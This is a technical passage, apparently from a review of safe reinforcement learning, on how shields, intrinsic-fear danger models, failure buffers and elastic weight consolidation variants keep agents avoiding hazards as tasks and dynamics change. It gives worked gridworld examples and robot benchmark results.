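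A second test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. During testing, oxygen began to fall twice as fast as the specification assumed. The repair kept the oxygen rule and dropped the requirement to reach divers at two of the depths. The submarine then always kept enough oxygen and scored 59 on average, whereas with the outdated shield it failed every time and scored 0.

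In both tests, the agent survived the event that broke the assumption. An agent that learns that (2,4) is deadly by entering it dies, so a repair can protect only later agents. The repair also relies on true-or-false signals that the expert defined beforehand, so the new rules cannot cover a hazard that none of those signals describes.

Choosing which guarantee to weaken is a safety decision. In the mine, Georgescu and colleagues judged an explosion to be worse than high water. The procedure also has no step for strengthening a rule again, so if the oxygen returned to normal, the submarine would still not be required to reach the deepest divers.

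### When the agent's own movements change

A worn wheel calls for a different update, because the hazards stay where they are and the agent's actions have new results. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, built a shield for robots whose mass, friction and other physical properties vary without the robot being able to measure them. It predicts the next state as a weighted sum of k functions that a neural network learned beforehand:

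$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t).$$

The functions g_i stay fixed. As the robot moves, the system adjusts only the weights b_i to fit recent transitions, which is quick and requires no retraining.

The shield also needs a safety margin to allow for prediction errors. *Conformal prediction* derives this margin from the model's past errors. With 99 past errors and an accepted failure rate of 2%, the margin is the 98th smallest error. The basic method assumes that past and future errors are interchangeable. A change in friction would violate that assumption, so Kwon and colleagues use a version that keeps adjusting the margin.

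The shield scores each action the policy suggests by subtracting twice the margin from the predicted distance to the nearest hazard. It subtracts the margin twice because the predicted positions of both the robot and the hazard may be wrong. If the predicted distance is 0.30 and the margin is 0.10, the score is 0.10 and the action passes. With a margin of 0.16, the score is −0.02 and the action fails. If every suggested action fails, the robot takes the one with the highest score.

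Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the average cost per step,

$$\text{cost rate} \le \delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds the margin and ε̄ reflects how often no safe action is available. Even with ε̄ = 0, a δ of 2% permits 20 violations in an episode of 1,000 steps. The bound is useful for a robot that can survive a few bumps, but not for one that a single mistake would destroy.

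The tests used two simulated robots on four tasks, with more obstacles than in training and physical properties outside the training range. Together with a training method that discourages unsafe actions, the shield balanced reward and safety better than six existing methods, even though those methods were given the true physical properties. The shield increased running time by 5% to 45%.

The prediction model first needed a million recorded steps. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if such recordings do not cover extreme conditions. The shield also needs the hazard locations as input, so it could allow for a worn wheel near (3,3) but would not detect that (2,4) had become deadly.

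### Learning the probabilities during training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The system counts transitions while the agent trains, estimates their probabilities and periodically rebuilds the shield. By default, the shield allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action meets that threshold, the shield allows the safest action and any within one percentage point of it.

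With little data, the estimate of an action's risk is a range. If that range is 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower end and allows it. The robust shield is the default, but it can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and choose an action at random. On the five-by-five grid, about a third of eight-move attempts would include at least one unprotected step.

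The tests covered five environments, with 100 runs of each. In one, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that carries a small risk at every step. Without a shield, 40.1% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. With the default shield, none were, but the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In another, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the shield reduced unsafe episodes from 99.2% to 3.9% and reward from 30.35 to 8.27.

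The shield does not guarantee the 95% target over a whole episode, because it ignores risks that the agent has already taken. In an aircraft task, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe. The shield must also look far enough ahead. On the two roads, which are 100 steps long, a shield that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer did not prevent any of the unsafe episodes.

More frequent updates did not reliably help. When the system rebuilt the shield every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the share of unsafe aircraft episodes rose from 7.0% to 12.9%. Brorholt and colleagues observed that a robust shield can keep the agent on an imperfect early route because a lack of data alone makes the alternatives look riskier.

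The method relies on the assumption that the environment does not change. If the agent has crossed (2,4) safely 1,000 times before the cell turns deadly, simple counting puts the risk above 5% only after 53 deaths. With the default schedule, the shield could also go almost 1,000 episodes without taking any of those deaths into account. A continual learner would have to discard or discount the old crossings after a change alarm.

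### Shields without a model

Other methods do not require a model from the designer. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes a shield that builds its own model during training by merging situations that tend to have similar continuations. What is learned in one situation can then apply to others. The shield significantly reduced unwanted exploration.

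*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) presents ADVICE, a shield that works without the model and learns to recognise safe and unsafe state-action pairs. The agent first trains without protection for 500 to 1,000 episodes. The system labels an action unsafe if it ended an episode in failure and safe if it reached a goal. It also labels each episode's first action safe and leaves out most of the actions in between.

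A neural network then compresses each labelled pair into a point. Training pulls points with the same label together and pushes the others apart, by minimising

$$L = y\,D^2 + (1-y)\max(0,\; m - D^2),$$

where D is the distance between two points, y is 1 if their labels match and 0 if they don't, and m sets how far apart different labels should be. The network also learns to reconstruct the original pairs, so that the points retain useful information.

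When the agent proposes an action, ADVICE finds the nearest labelled points and allows the action if at least K of them are safe. Otherwise it looks for alternatives that pass the same test and picks the one with the highest expected reward. If it finds none, it allows the original action. ADVICE raises K when recent violations are unusually frequent and lowers K when they are unusually rare.

ADVICE had about 50% fewer safety violations than existing methods while keeping a competitive reward, but it has no proof of safety and needs accidents to learn from. A lone rover could not survive the unprotected phase. Black holes would also erase the record of the final action, from which ADVICE gets its unsafe labels.

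The shield also handles new hazards poorly, because the unprotected phase changes K but not the labelled points. Deaths at (2,4) would make the shield stricter everywhere. But if all the points nearest to the fatal move were labelled safe before the change, the shield would still allow that move, even at its strictest setting. To block it, the system would have to relabel the old data and retrain the network, whereas a table like ShieldPPO's would need only one new entry.

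### What a shield can hide

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, describes shielding as a way to ensure provable safety. The proof applies only to the model used to build the shield. For a continual learner, the main practical advantage is speed, because a correct new shield protects the agent starting with its next move, without retraining the policy.

A shield can also hide forgetting in the underlying policy. Suppose later training makes the policy prefer "right" at (1,4) again. The shield replaces that move every time, so the agent never enters (2,4). Its cost is zero and its trajectory safety rate is 1, just as if the policy still avoided the hazard. The agent also gets no new experience of the hazard from which the policy could relearn to avoid it.

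In the mine experiment, Georgescu and colleagues report perfect compliance in testing, but the shield had to replace 19% of the agent's proposed actions because they were forbidden. A shielded agent can therefore have a perfect safety record even when its own policy is poor. The replacements are not evidence of forgetting, because the test conditions were new to the agent.

Researchers should therefore report how often the shield replaces an action. Kwon and colleagues report that their shield ran its full check on 7% to 29% of steps, but many of the checked actions may have been safe, so these figures do not measure replacements. A rising replacement rate is also hard to interpret, because the map may have gained entries or the agent may be spending more time near hazards. Counting replacements per visit to each safety-critical state, with the map held fixed, rules out both explanations.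 The probes in the test schedule are a more direct measure, provided the experimenter switches the shield off first.

If the shield is reliable and permanent, a forgetful policy mainly lowers reward, because the replacement moves may be poor. The danger arises when the protection lapses, which may happen because a warning expires too early, a sensor fails, or an operator copies the policy to a machine without a shield. The agent then follows its policy, which at (1,4) means moving right.

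## Why a trained policy forgets the hazards it avoids

Successfully avoiding a hazard can by itself lead a policy to prefer a fatal move, even if the world has not changed and the agent has no new task to learn.

### How safe experience erases a warning

Many agents choose their moves with a value network, which estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state. A widely used example is the deep Q-network (DQN). For each recorded transition it trains on, a DQN moves its estimate Q(s,a) towards a target,

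$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the action ended the attempt, the target is r alone.

Take an agent at (2,3) when (3,3) is the only hazard. Ignoring the discount, moving right is worth −1, because the agent pays for the step and dies, while the best safe move is worth 45. Suppose the network has learned both numbers from early accidents. It can then lose the warning as follows:

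1. The agent stops entering (3,3), so it records no new failures.
2. Safe transitions gradually push the old failures out of the replay buffer. If the buffer holds 100,000 steps, the last failure is gone 100,000 steps after the agent stops failing.
3. No remaining training example contains the fatal move, so nothing corrects the network's estimate of it.
4. The network keeps training on safe moves, such as moving right from (2,2), which is worth 44. All its estimates depend on the same weights, so these updates can also raise the estimate for moving right from (2,3).
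5. Once that estimate overtakes the one for the best safe move, the agent enters (3,3) again.

If 1,000 updates raise the estimate by 0.5, closing the gap of 46 takes 92,000 updates. With one update per step, the next accident comes about 192,000 steps after the last one: 100,000 steps until the buffer discards the old record, then 92,000 for the estimate to rise. The new accident adds one record to the buffer of 100,000. If each update uses 32 randomly chosen records, the network trains on that record about 32 times before the buffer discards it, so it may take several accidents to bring the estimate back down.

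A larger buffer delays the problem but doesn't remove it. If an agent fails 1,000 times in its first 100,000 steps, never fails again, and keeps every record, failures make up 1% of its data then and 0.01% after ten million steps. Random exploration adds some new failures, but each one is another accident. PPO discards its data after each round of updates, so old failures leave its training data almost immediately.

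A table of values avoids this problem because its entry for moving right from (2,3) changes only when the agent makes that move. The entry stays at −1 however often the agent moves right elsewhere, and it remains correct as long as the environment stays the same.

### The Sisyphean curse

In *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning*, Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) named this problem after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to push a boulder up a hill forever. They describe a cycle in which training on data that includes failures produces a safe policy, the safe policy produces data without failures, and training on that data makes the policy dangerous again.

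Adventure Seeker is a simple game built to demonstrate this forgetting. The player's position on a hill is a number between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player left or right by 0.01, plus random noise, and earns a reward equal to the new height. Going past either end is fatal, so the most rewarding positions are right beside a fatal drop. A DQN quickly learned to turn back near the top. But as training continued, it kept switching between that policy and one that always moved right, and deaths settled at a constant rate.

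The same happened in Cart-Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A DQN typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times and never stopped failing. Lipton and colleagues also tested a variant that learned only from its current policy, which did not solve the problem in either game. The experiments were small, with five runs per method and networks with a single hidden layer of 128 units.

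### Intrinsic fear

The remedy that Lipton and colleagues propose, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network called a danger model, which predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next k steps. Whenever the agent dies, the last k states go into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that attempt go into a safe buffer. The danger model trains on equal numbers from each. Leaving out the discount, the DQN's target becomes

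$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda\, d(s'),$$

where d(s′) is the predicted probability and λ, the *fear factor*, sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a move costs 1 and leads to a state whose best action is worth 40. The ordinary target is 39. If the danger model gives that state a probability of 0.6 and λ is 40, the target falls to 15.

The danger model resists this forgetting because its buffer keeps every catastrophe, which is feasible because catastrophes are rare. Danger states make up half of every training batch, even if the last catastrophe happened millions of steps ago. The penalty also begins several steps before the hazard, so a policy that drifts towards it can turn back before another catastrophe.

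Old hazards can still lose influence as the agent discovers new ones. If 1,000 of the stored danger states come from accidents at (3,3) and 9,000 from accidents at (2,4), only 5% of each batch concerns (3,3).

With intrinsic fear, all the agents in Adventure Seeker stopped dying within 14 runs of the game. In Cart-Pole, the more successful agents had only a few hundred failures over millions of steps. In the Atari game Seaquest, where Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe, the agents scored much higher than an ordinary DQN but died about as often. They seemed to lose fewer lives early on and later to trade lives for points, which a penalty doesn't prevent if the points are worth more.

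The number of steps k, called the *fear radius*, must be large enough for the agent to react in time. Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius in Cart-Pole. In the unsuccessful runs, the danger model gave a probability above 0.5 only for the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave earlier states a probability between 0.1 and 0.5. The researchers therefore raised the radius to 20 for Cart-Pole. A radius of 5 was enough for Adventure Seeker and Seaquest.

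If the radius is too large, every state can be labeled dangerous. Early Cart-Pole episodes lasted fewer than 20 steps, so every state went into the danger buffer and training failed. Raising the fear factor gradually from zero over a million steps solved this. The five-by-five grid has no equally easy fix, because every cell is within four moves of (3,3) and a radius of 4 could label any of them dangerous.

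### The price of fear

A later version of the paper, *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, proves a limit on how much reward the penalty can cost. Suppose all rewards are between 0 and 1, and the best policy is in a danger state with probability at most ε. Then

$$\eta(\tilde\pi) \ge \eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\varepsilon,$$

where η is the average reward per step, π* is the best policy without the penalty and π̃ is the best policy with it. The proof is short. Under the penalty, π* would lose at most λε, and π̃ does at least as well as π* there. Removing the penalty can only raise the score of π̃.

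With the fear factor λ = 0.5 used in Seaquest and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With λ = 40, as in Adventure Seeker, it could be as much as 0.4, and the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 2.5%. The best policy in that game may well have an ε above 2.5%, since the reward is highest beside the drop. So λ should be large enough to outweigh the reward for approaching the hazard, but a large λ sacrifices little reward only if good routes stay away from danger.

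This theorem limits lost reward, not the number of accidents, and it assumes an accurate danger model. A second theorem covers imperfect models and shows that the additional loss shrinks as the number of training examples grows. However, the proof uses a very loose bound. For a class of models with a VC dimension of 1,000, the bound requires about 320 million examples to guarantee an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

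Like ShieldPPO, intrinsic fear works only if the agent recognises each catastrophe when it happens. It also needs a record of the states before the catastrophe, and a black hole would destroy that record.

### Interference and changed dynamics

An agent may die at a hazard it used to avoid because its data no longer includes old failures, or because training on a new task has overwritten the avoidance. For example, if the goal moves to (5,1), the agent practises moving right along the bottom row, and those updates can also raise the value of moving right from (2,3).

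*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of interference in simulated parking. The agents learned four tasks in turn, with parking spaces at different angles and 500,000 steps per task. Success on the first task dropped sharply as soon as the second began, both for PPO and for Drama, which learns a model of the environment and trains a PPO agent inside it. By the end, PPO's success on the first three tasks had fallen by about 90 percentage points on average.

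Soft actor-critic (SAC), with a replay buffer of a million steps, kept its performance on the first task until about step 1,250,000. By then the buffer had overwritten the first 250,000 steps, half of its data from that task. Those steps probably contained most of the crashes, because the agent was still learning to park during them. A buffer that discards its oldest records first therefore tends to lose failures before successes.

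When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four tasks throughout training, the agents did about as well on each as agents trained on that task alone. The networks therefore had enough capacity for all four, and the order of the data caused the forgetting. They measured successful parking and did not separate crashes from timeouts, so their results do not show how much of the drop in performance came from forgetting hazards.

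An agent can also die in a hazard it remembers perfectly because its old manoeuvre for avoiding it no longer works, as with the worn wheel. The network may still give entering (3,3) a very low value, but its value for "up" at (3,1) doesn't reflect that this action can now lead there.

An experimenter can tell these causes apart by saving a copy of the policy while it is still safe, and later running both the saved and the current policy in simulation:

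| Cause | Current policy beside the hazard | Saved policy under present conditions | Training a copy on the old task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures missing from the data | Prefers an unsafe move | Still avoids the hazard | Also forgets |
| Interference from a new task | Prefers an unsafe move | Still avoids the hazard | Does not forget |
| Changed dynamics | Makes the same moves as before | Hits the hazard | Avoids it only under the old dynamics |

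The last column requires a second training run of the same length without the task change. Timing alone can mislead. For example, SAC did not begin to forget its first task until 750,000 steps after the new one started. The causes can also occur together. Coursey and colleagues saw safety costs rise at task changes even though the safety rule stayed the same, but a robot that loses a leg both needs new movements and starts training on new data.

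### Newer evidence on forgetting

The 2016 experiments did not show whether the curse was peculiar to small DQNs. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the underlying problem is much more general. The paper tests for forgetting by training a learner on its own predicted outcomes. These contain no new information, so if the learner's predictions change on average, it has forgotten something. By this measure, neural networks forgot in every setting tested, even when the data came from a fixed distribution. In a DQN learning Cart-Pole, forgetting rose and fell with the training error.

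This measure matters for hazards because, as Sanati and colleagues point out, a learner can lose knowledge without an immediate drop in performance. An agent that has forgotten the hazard at (3,3) keeps its perfect score until it next goes there. Sanati and colleagues also cite evidence that a value network's preferred actions can change in a large share of states after a few updates, so forgetting may be much more sudden than the slow drift in the grid example.

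Exact Bayesian learners, which update their beliefs by the rules of probability, provably do not forget. Neural networks only approximate this, and in experiments a moderate amount of forgetting made their training more efficient. This is a reason to protect knowledge of hazards specifically instead of trying to stop all forgetting. Network design can also reduce forgetting. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) uses units that respond to few inputs. An update for one state then disturbs others less, so the network behaves a little more like a table with a separate entry for each state.

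Further training can also damage larger systems. In *MindDrive* (2025), a driving model did best after two rounds of online reinforcement learning. More rounds cut its success rate from 55.1% to 45.1%, which the paper attributes to forgetting as the policy overfitted recent experience. However, *RL's Razor* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced the earlier abilities of language models and simulated robots less than supervised fine-tuning did. Those tests covered general abilities, which a model could keep while losing a rarely used precaution.

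Few studies so far have directly measured whether agents forget to avoid hazards. Anisimov and colleagues did, using critical-state scores that measure what a retrained agent would do beside each old hazard.

### Buffers reserved for failures

Many researchers now deliberately store failures for training. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) splits the replay buffer into safe and unsafe parts and draws extra samples from the unsafe part, explicitly to prevent forgetting. *FAR* (2026) keeps a robot's failures in a separate buffer from expert demonstrations and successes, and uses all three to train the network that evaluates the robot's actions. *Self-ReSET* (2026) stores the beginnings of a language model's own unsafe chains of reasoning so that the model can learn to recover from them.

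*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a network much like the 2016 danger model to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will get through the next H steps without a failure. The network trains on a fixed ratio of safe and unsafe examples from separate buffers, because failures become rare as the robot improves and the network would otherwise forget them. Ju and colleagues use the prediction to correct the robot's actions directly, whereas Lipton and colleagues lower the learning target.

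Intrinsic fear gives every state within the fear radius the same label and weight, whereas Ju and colleagues give less weight to states further from the failure. If the weight drops by 10% per step, a state 20 steps before a fall counts for 12% as much as the fall itself. The best horizon was 25 steps, or half a second. A horizon of 50 steps tended to make the robot too cautious, much as too large a fear radius does.

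The robot withstood pushes and disturbed movements better than robots trained with PPO alone or with a different learned safety filter. But the main comparison of design choices varied the horizon, not the buffers, so it is unclear how much the protected failures contributed.

Replaying failures more often may not be enough. Lipton and colleagues tried this with an ordinary DQN and found no improvement. They concluded that the agent also needed a penalty for entering the wider danger zone around a failure. A likely reason is that replaying a fatal move mainly lowers the value of that move, while a danger model also penalises the states leading up to it.

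Old failures can also give a false picture of current risk. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) used a smaller buffer of recent experience because this seemed to give better estimates of how likely the current policy was to fail. If a robot often fell near a ledge before it learned to balance, its old records exaggerate the current danger. But a record that (3,3) destroys whatever enters it stays accurate until the hazard disappears, because it does not depend on skill. A designer could therefore use recent data to estimate the current risk of falling and keep fatal locations in a permanent buffer.

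A protected buffer can preserve only recorded failures. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a safety network whose buffer came entirely from a cautious policy. The buffer held few examples of the riskier actions that the network would later have to evaluate, so the network had little chance to learn about them in the first place. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues instead give the agent a few examples of dangerous situations. The agent stores them in a memory and receives a penalty when its recent observations resemble them. It can then learn to avoid a fatal state without entering it, as a lone rover would need to, but the study did not test whether the avoidance lasts through later training.

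## Keeping old hazards in the weights: penalties, replay and cost signals

A protected buffer keeps old accidents in the training data. A designer can also penalize changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier tasks, as *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) does. Coursey and colleagues built two methods on EWC that are meant to preserve safety as well as skill, and compared them with six others on robots whose bodies or tasks keep changing.

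### How elastic weight consolidation works

When a task ends, EWC saves the network's weights and estimates how important each one was. While the network trains on the next task, it minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\Delta_i^2.$$

Here θ is the network's weights, L_new is the ordinary loss on the new task, F_i is the importance of weight i, Δ_i is the difference between that weight's current and saved values, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its saved value, and the pull is stronger for weights that are more important or have moved further.

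Suppose a network has two weights, both at 0 after training on the old task, and the new task's loss is ½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½(θ₂ − 1)², so training on it alone would move both weights to 1. With EWC, each weight settles at 1/(1 + λF_i). If λ = 10, F₁ = 0.9 and F₂ = 0.025, the first weight stops at 0.1 and the second at 0.8. The network keeps most of what the first weight did for the old task and learns the new task mainly by changing the second.

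The importance comes from N moves recorded at the end of the old task. For move n, the effect of weight i on the log-probability of the chosen action is

$$g_{n,i} = \frac{\partial \log \pi(a_n|s_n)}{\partial \theta_i},$$

calculated with the saved weights. The importance is the average of its square:

$$F_i \approx \frac{g_{1,i}^2 + g_{2,i}^2 + \dots + g_{N,i}^2}{N}.$$

A weight is important if a small change to it would noticeably alter the probabilities of the actions that the agent took.

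Every finished task adds another penalty. If three earlier tasks had all saved the first weight at 0 with the same importance, it would settle at 1/28, or about 0.04, and the network would be harder to teach. A network can also become less able to adapt for other reasons, according to research cited in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Coursey and colleagues calculate each weight's importance from the moves in the last episode of each task, which can leave out states near a hazard. On the five-by-five grid, an agent that finishes its first task on the route through (1,4) and (5,4) passes through only one of the four cells next to the hazard at (3,3), which is (3,4). A weight that affects behaviour only at (2,3) would therefore get an importance of zero, and later training could change it freely. Recording extra moves in a simulator,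 from every safety-critical state, would fix this.

### Adding cost to the reward or to the importance

EWC preserves whatever the agent learned, safe or not. *Safe EWC* tries to make sure that the agent learns something safe in the first place, by training it on the reward

$$r_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = r(s,a) - 5\,C(s,a).$$

Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) introduced the method in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*. They chose the factor of 5 by dividing the highest reward that PPO with EWC had reached by the highest cost, so that reward and cost would matter about equally. At each step, their simulated cheetah receives a reward roughly equal to its speed in metres per second, and a cost of 1 if it exceeds 3.2096 metres per second. With the penalty, the cheetah gains by breaking the limit only if it runs faster than about 8.2 metres per second.

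The same factor would be too small on the five-by-five grid. Walking straight into (3,3) would score −9 instead of −4, still much better than the −100 from wandering for 100 steps. The factor would have to exceed 96 to make wandering the better choice.

*Cost-Fisher EWC* leaves the reward alone and changes the importance of each weight:

$$F_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{g_{1,i}^2}{1+c_1} + \frac{g_{2,i}^2}{1+c_2} + \dots + \frac{g_{N,i}^2}{1+c_N}\right),$$

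where c_n is the cost of move n. A move without cost counts fully, while one with a cost of 9 counts a tenth. The idea is to let later training change the weights behind costly moves while protecting the rest. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix still subtracts the cost from the reward, but the text says that this method doesn't.)

The formula suggests why this might achieve little. In the speed benchmarks the cost is either 0 or 1, so a violation only halves a move's contribution to the importances. If the robot breaks the limit on every recorded move, all the importances halve, which has the same effect as halving λ. Making a network weight easier to change also doesn't push it towards safer behaviour, because the reward still ignores the cost.

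### Replay and constrained optimization

*Experience replay* across tasks keeps old behaviour in the training data instead of protecting the weights. Coursey and colleagues stored the latest five million steps and trained on batches that were half old experience and half new. They took this mix from CLEAR, an earlier replay method, but didn't train the network to imitate its past behaviour, as CLEAR does. They also used PPO, which learns best from its own recent experience, whereas CLEAR used an algorithm designed for older data.

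Three other comparison methods limit cost but have no mechanism for remembering earlier tasks. *Constrained policy optimization* (CPO) chooses each new policy π by solving

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C(s,a)\right] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The *advantage* A is how much more return an action is expected to bring than the current policy's average, and A_C is the same difference for cost. J_C(π_k) is the expected cost of the current policy, and the term after it estimates how much the update would change that cost. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the current one, where the estimate is reliable. With a limit of 25, an agent whose expected cost is 10 can accept an update that adds at most 15, while an agent at 30 needs one that removes at least 5. CPO solves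 an approximation of this problem.

*Lagrangian PPO* puts a price ν on cost and solves

$$\max_\theta\, \min_{\nu \ge 0}\; L^{\text{PPO}}(\theta) - \nu\, L^{\text{PPO}}_C(\theta),$$

where the second term is PPO's objective with cost in place of reward. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. A variant, CPPO-PID, sets the price from the current excess, the accumulated excess and the latest increase. If the limit is 25 and the cost jumps from 30 to 45, the excess of 20 and the increase of 15 both raise the price, so it reacts faster.

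The penalty weight is a single number for the whole policy. It reflects how strict training currently has to be, not which states are dangerous, so it cannot help an agent remember that (3,3) is a hazard.

### Three robot benchmarks

In the first benchmark, the cheetah starts intact, loses its back leg, recovers it, loses its front leg, and so on through eight stages of a million steps each. The second benchmark puts a four-legged "ant" through the same sequence, but the ant loses both back legs or both front legs, and its speed limit is 2.6222 metres per second. According to the 2025 paper, the damage is this drastic because when only mass or friction changed, the agent could learn one policy that worked in every condition and didn't need continual learning.

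Both robots earn reward for speed, which conflicts directly with the speed limit. A robot that can barely crawl also has a low cost, so cost has to be judged together with reward.

In the third benchmark, a robot arm learns to close a tap, press a button and close a drawer, then repeats the three tasks, with two million steps for each. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, in a random position that the agent can observe. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lies flat. The episode continues after the mug falls.

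The table shows averages over five training runs per method. Forgetting is the normalized measure defined earlier, calculated from reward for the cheetah and ant and from task success for the arm.

| Method | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: cost | Ant: forgetting | Ant: cost | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.242 | 7,368 | 0.022 | 9,181 | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
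| PPO with EWC | 0.242 | 6,423 | 0.008 | 11,062 | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| CPO | 0.588 | 496 | 0.303 | 886 | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 0.284 | 831 | 0.001 | 1,010 | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.242 | 577 | 0.013 | 801 | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 0.180 | 393 | 0.051 | 312 | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 0.221 | 6,294 | 0.006 | 11,209 | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

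### Results on the cheetah and the ant

On the cheetah, Safe EWC had the lowest cost and forgot much less than CPO, with a slightly higher reward (1,631 against 1,536). But its cost varied so much between runs that the standard deviation, 452, exceeded the mean. Its advantage was clearest on the intact cheetah, where its cost was 433 and CPO's was 832. With the front leg missing, Safe EWC had a higher cost than CPO (359 against 39). In the 2025 paper, which used slightly different settings, Safe EWC had a cost of only 17 in the same condition.

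The result on the ant is more solid, because Safe EWC's cost of 312 was far below CPO's 886 and both varied little. Safe EWC's low forgetting score is less informative, because it averages a loss in one condition with improvements in the other two. When the ant returned to running without front legs, its reward was on average 783 points lower than when it had left off. The CPO figures for the ant are the same in both papers, so the 2026 comparison is not an independent replication.

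It is unclear how much EWC contributes to these results. Plain PPO and PPO with EWC had the same forgetting score on the cheetah, and their costs differed by less than the variation between runs. The low cost of Safe EWC may come almost entirely from the penalty in the reward. Coursey and colleagues added components to PPO one at a time, but they did not test PPO with the penalty and without EWC, which would settle the question.

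The 2025 paper credited EWC with reducing forgetting. On returning to the intact cheetah, CPO lost 46.6% of its earlier reward, PPO with EWC lost 26.1%, and Safe EWC lost 19.6%. However, the full sequence included no plain PPO agent, and CPO builds on a different algorithm that learns faster, so it had more reward to lose. In a shorter, two-task test, EWC at any strength reduced forgetting compared with plain PPO, but a stronger penalty did not reliably reduce it further.

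Cost-Fisher EWC was about as unsafe as PPO with EWC on both robots. On the ant, these two methods had the highest rewards and the highest costs. Remembering how to run fast can make an agent more dangerous if it has never had a reason to obey the speed limit.

Experience replay had the lowest forgetting score on the cheetah, 0.173, and a low cost of 667, but mostly because it learned so little: its average reward was 505, about a quarter of PPO's. On the ant and the arm, the buffer ran out of memory. These results are weak evidence against replay in general, because PPO is poorly suited to learning from old data.

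### Results on the arm

On the arm, Safe EWC cut the cost from CPO's 69,000 to about 25,000, but its success rate was only 14%, compared with CPO's 85%. The results for the separate jobs make the comparison less favourable still:

| Job | CPO: success | CPO: cost | Safe EWC: success | Safe EWC: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the tap | 65% | 106,108 | 3% | 16,750 |
| Press the button | 100% | 8,388 | 39% | 42,172 |
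| Close the drawer | 90% | 91,957 | 0% | 16,121 |

Safe EWC had a low cost on the two jobs it almost never completed. On the only job it completed fairly often, its cost was five times CPO's. CPPO-PID had the lowest cost of all but succeeded only 1% of the time. An arm that stays away from the goal also stays away from the mug, so the low costs are not evidence that either method learned to work around an obstacle.

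The low forgetting scores have the same explanation, since an agent cannot forget a task it never learned. CPPO-PID's score of −0.618 comes from dividing a tiny change in success by another tiny number, so it does not indicate a large improvement.

The settings may have made the task harder than intended. The factor of 5 in Safe EWC suits a cost of 0 or 1, but a mug lying flat has a cost of 90, which subtracts 450 points at every step. Coursey and colleagues acknowledge that changing the scale of the reward can reduce task success. They also kept the cheetah's cost limit of 25 for CPO and the two Lagrangian methods, reasoning that a tilt of 25 degrees is acceptable. But in CPO's formula the limit applies to the total cost of an episode. Ignoring the discount, 25 degrees spread over 500 steps is an average tilt of 0.05 degrees. Such a strict limit could explain why the Lagrangian methods hardly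 learned anything.

### Cost spikes when the task changes

CPO's cost rose sharply when the arm first switched from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug had not changed. It rose sharply again when the button task came back. Coursey and colleagues take this as a sign that CPO forgets its safety constraints when the reward changes.

The first spike starts because the arm is following its old policy in a situation where that policy is no longer safe. Forgetting cannot explain the start of the spike, because training on the new task has not yet changed the network's weights at the moment of the switch. Later updates may also damage what the agent learned about avoiding the mug, but the cost curve doesn't separate the two effects.

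The second spike is better evidence of forgetting, because the agent had already learned to press the button safely and had then trained on the drawer and the tap for four million steps. An experimenter could confirm the forgetting by comparing the agent with a copy of the policy saved at the end of the first button stage. The published forgetting scores can't be used for this check because they leave out cost.

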